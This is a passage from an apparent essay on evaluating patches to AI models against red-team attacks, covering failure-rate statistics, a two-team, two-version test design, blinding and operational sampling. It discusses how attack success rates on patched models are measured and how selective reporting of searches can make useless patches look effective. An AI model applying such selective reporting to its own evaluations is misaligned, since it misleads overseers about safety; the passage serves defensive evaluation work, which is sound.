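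A developer can also restart the search after each failure until one search runs for a long time without finding any. Suppose a team finds one failure per 100 hours on average, and after each failure the developer makes a patch that does nothing. Each new search has a 5% chance of lasting 300 hours without a failure. After 14 searches, the chance that at least one has done so is just over 50%. If the developer reports only that search, the useless patches will appear to have worked. To prevent this, the developer should set the length of the final test in advance and publish the earlier searches.

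### The easiest error sets the time to first failure

Suppose attackers find each error independently at its own constant rate. The rates add up, so the mean time to first failure is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_n}.$$

A model might have one error that a team finds at a rate of 1 per hour, and 100 errors that the team finds at 0.001 per hour each. The total rate is 1.1 per hour, so the mean time to first failure is about 0.9 hours. The easy error comes first in 91% of searches. If the developer patches only that error, the total rate falls to 0.1 per hour and the mean time rises to 10 hours, which is 11 times as long, although 100 of the 101 errors remain.

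The measure can also understate a large improvement. If the developer instead patched 50 of the hard errors and left the easy one, half of the errors would be gone, but the mean would rise only from 0.91 to 0.95 hours.

Letting the team continue after its first success in the unpatched model would help show whether the patch removed only the error it targeted or also made others harder to find. Suppose the team needs about 9 more hours on average to find a second, different error in the unpatched model. If the first failure in the patched model then takes 10 hours, the developer can see that the patch removed one easy error and left the others about as hard to find as before.

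Progress is much slower once the developer has fixed the easy error. To double the time to first failure again, from 10 hours to 20, the developer would have to remove 50 of the 100 hard errors. Even with immediate, perfect patches, finding those 50 would take about 690 hours on average.

Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. They explain that faults which cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later repair reduces the failure rate by less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

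Counting errors this way requires a rule for what one error is. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) avoids the word "fault" in its analysis because programmers can repair the same failure in different ways, and each repair may change how the program handles other inputs. It uses *failure region* for the set of failing inputs that a particular change removes. By this definition, the easy error and each of the hard ones are separate failure regions for the patch in the example, though a more general patch might remove several together.

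A single time to first failure also gives a very imprecise estimate of the mean. If one search takes seven hours, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 2 to 280 hours. Five searches that average seven hours narrow it to about 3 to 22 hours.

The fuzzing experiment described earlier shows that a single waiting time can mislead. After 24 hours, Böhme's estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path, combined with the program's speed, implied an average wait of about 15 minutes. But the program had found its most recent new path only a few seconds earlier, so someone who looked only at that gap would have expected new paths every few seconds.

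### Two teams and two versions

To separate the effect of a patch from the effect of the team, evaluators need four sets of results. The people who found the original errors and a fresh red team should each attack both the unpatched and the patched model. The developer should not change either version during the test.

Each person should attack both versions, in random order, because people differ a great deal in skill. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, workers fooled the unchanging model at different rates in different rounds because their individual success rates differed. With this design, a skilled attacker raises both results. However, people carry tactics from one version to the other. The developer can check for this by also comparing only each person's first session. That comparison is less precise but can't contain any carry-over.

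The attackers shouldn't know which version they face, and neither should the judges who decide whether an attack succeeded. A new filter may reveal the version by slowing the answers down or producing a different refusal message. To prevent this, the developer can add a delay to the faster version and use one refusal message for both.

An equal budget means that human attackers get the same hours and tools for each version. An attacking program also needs the same opportunity to train against each one, since the Go attackers often failed against a patched version until they had practised on it. The developer must give each version of the model the same computing power too, because a patched model that spends longer on each answer might do better even if the patch removed no errors. Tseng and colleagues treat an agent's ability to overcome its weaknesses by using more computing power during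 play as a separate kind of robustness.

The success rule must define how harmful an answer has to be and how many tries count as one attack. As with GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6, two models with the same average success rate per try can have very different success rates after 20 tries, depending on whether the successes come from all prompts or only a few.

Temperature, an ordinary setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, can cause such a difference. When Chouldechova and colleagues changed it, the average success rate for a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. The developer should therefore run both versions with the same settings as well as the same rule.

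We can apply the design to the two-region example, in which the patch removed region A and left almost all of region B. The table shows the expected number of successes if each team sends 400 probes at each version, and the factor by which each team's success rate falls, with a 95% interval.

| | Unpatched model | Patched model | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old team | 80 | 4 | 20-fold (7 to 54) |
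| Fresh team | 80 | 40 | 2-fold (1.4 to 2.8) |

The fresh team's result shows that the patch halved the success rate of people who search both regions equally. The old team's rate fell by a factor ten times as large, because the patch matched its habits. In the notation used for the UK AI Security Institute's returning experts, $g=2$ and $h=10$. The factor for those experts' growing skill, $s$, cancels here because each team attacks both versions during the same period.

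The intervals don't overlap, so 1,600 probes are enough to show that the patch helped much more against the old team. With 100 probes for each combination, the fresh team would expect 20 successes before the patch and 10 after it, and chance could just about explain that difference. Real tests would need more probes than this calculation suggests, because one person's attacks resemble one another.

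If both teams' rates had fallen by about the same factor, the patch would probably be general, unless the fresh team shared the old team's habits. If the fresh team's rate had fallen further, the most likely reason would be that the old team had already learned to work around the patch.

The developer should also run every attack that succeeds on one version against the other, as Redwood did, to look for errors that the patch created. Because of target-model selection, even a harmless patch will seem to have created a few. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of software repair either assume that every repair works or average out the ones that don't, although a bad repair can do unlimited damage. They see no way to be confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

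The result applies to one patch. If the developer retrained the model with another random seed or a different mix of examples, the new patch might remove a different failure region. A developer that wants to know whether its patching method works in general has to repeat the test on several patches.

### What this design still misses

The two teams' results don't measure errors that neither team looks for. Adding more teams helps, but probably less than it would if each team missed errors independently. Two teams that each miss 30% of a model's errors would together miss only 9% if their misses were independent, but could miss as much as 30% if the same errors are hard for both.

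Engineers have met a similar problem when they have separate teams write several versions of one program, in the hope that the versions won't fail together. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments found that this made systems more reliable, but much less so than independent failures would have. Some inputs are simply harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. Red teams may have the same weakness if some errors are hard for anyone to imagine. (Overlap estimates are also too low in that situation.)

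The design also doesn't measure how often an error occurs in use. Frankl and colleagues compare *debug testing*, which looks for failures wherever the tester expects them, with *operational testing*, which uses inputs as they would occur in practice. They show that the method that finds the most failures may not produce the most reliable program. Suppose a red team finds ten errors that each cause one failure per million uses, while a random sample of ordinary use reveals one error that causes 100. Fixing all ten of the red team's errors would prevent only a tenth as many failures as fixing the other one. Frankl and colleagues don't consider severity in their comparison, however, and for a model that might help someone build a weapon, one of the rare errors could matter most.

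Neither team's ratio in the two-region example gives the reduction in failures in ordinary use, but a developer can calculate it if they can sort the attacks by region and know how many failures each region causes in use. Attack success fell to zero in region A and hardly changed in region B. Weighting these results by the 60 and 40 failures that the regions caused per 10,000 uses gives the correct reduction, 60%. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* addresses a more formal version of this problem for protection systems whose test inputs differ from those in use.

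This correction fails if both teams miss a region. Suppose region C causes another 50 failures per 10,000 uses, and neither team probes it. The weighted estimate is still 60%, but failures in use have fallen only from 150 to 90, or by 40%. The developer should therefore also check a random sample of ordinary uses. A sample of 1,000 would contain about five failures from region C, though it would miss much rarer errors.
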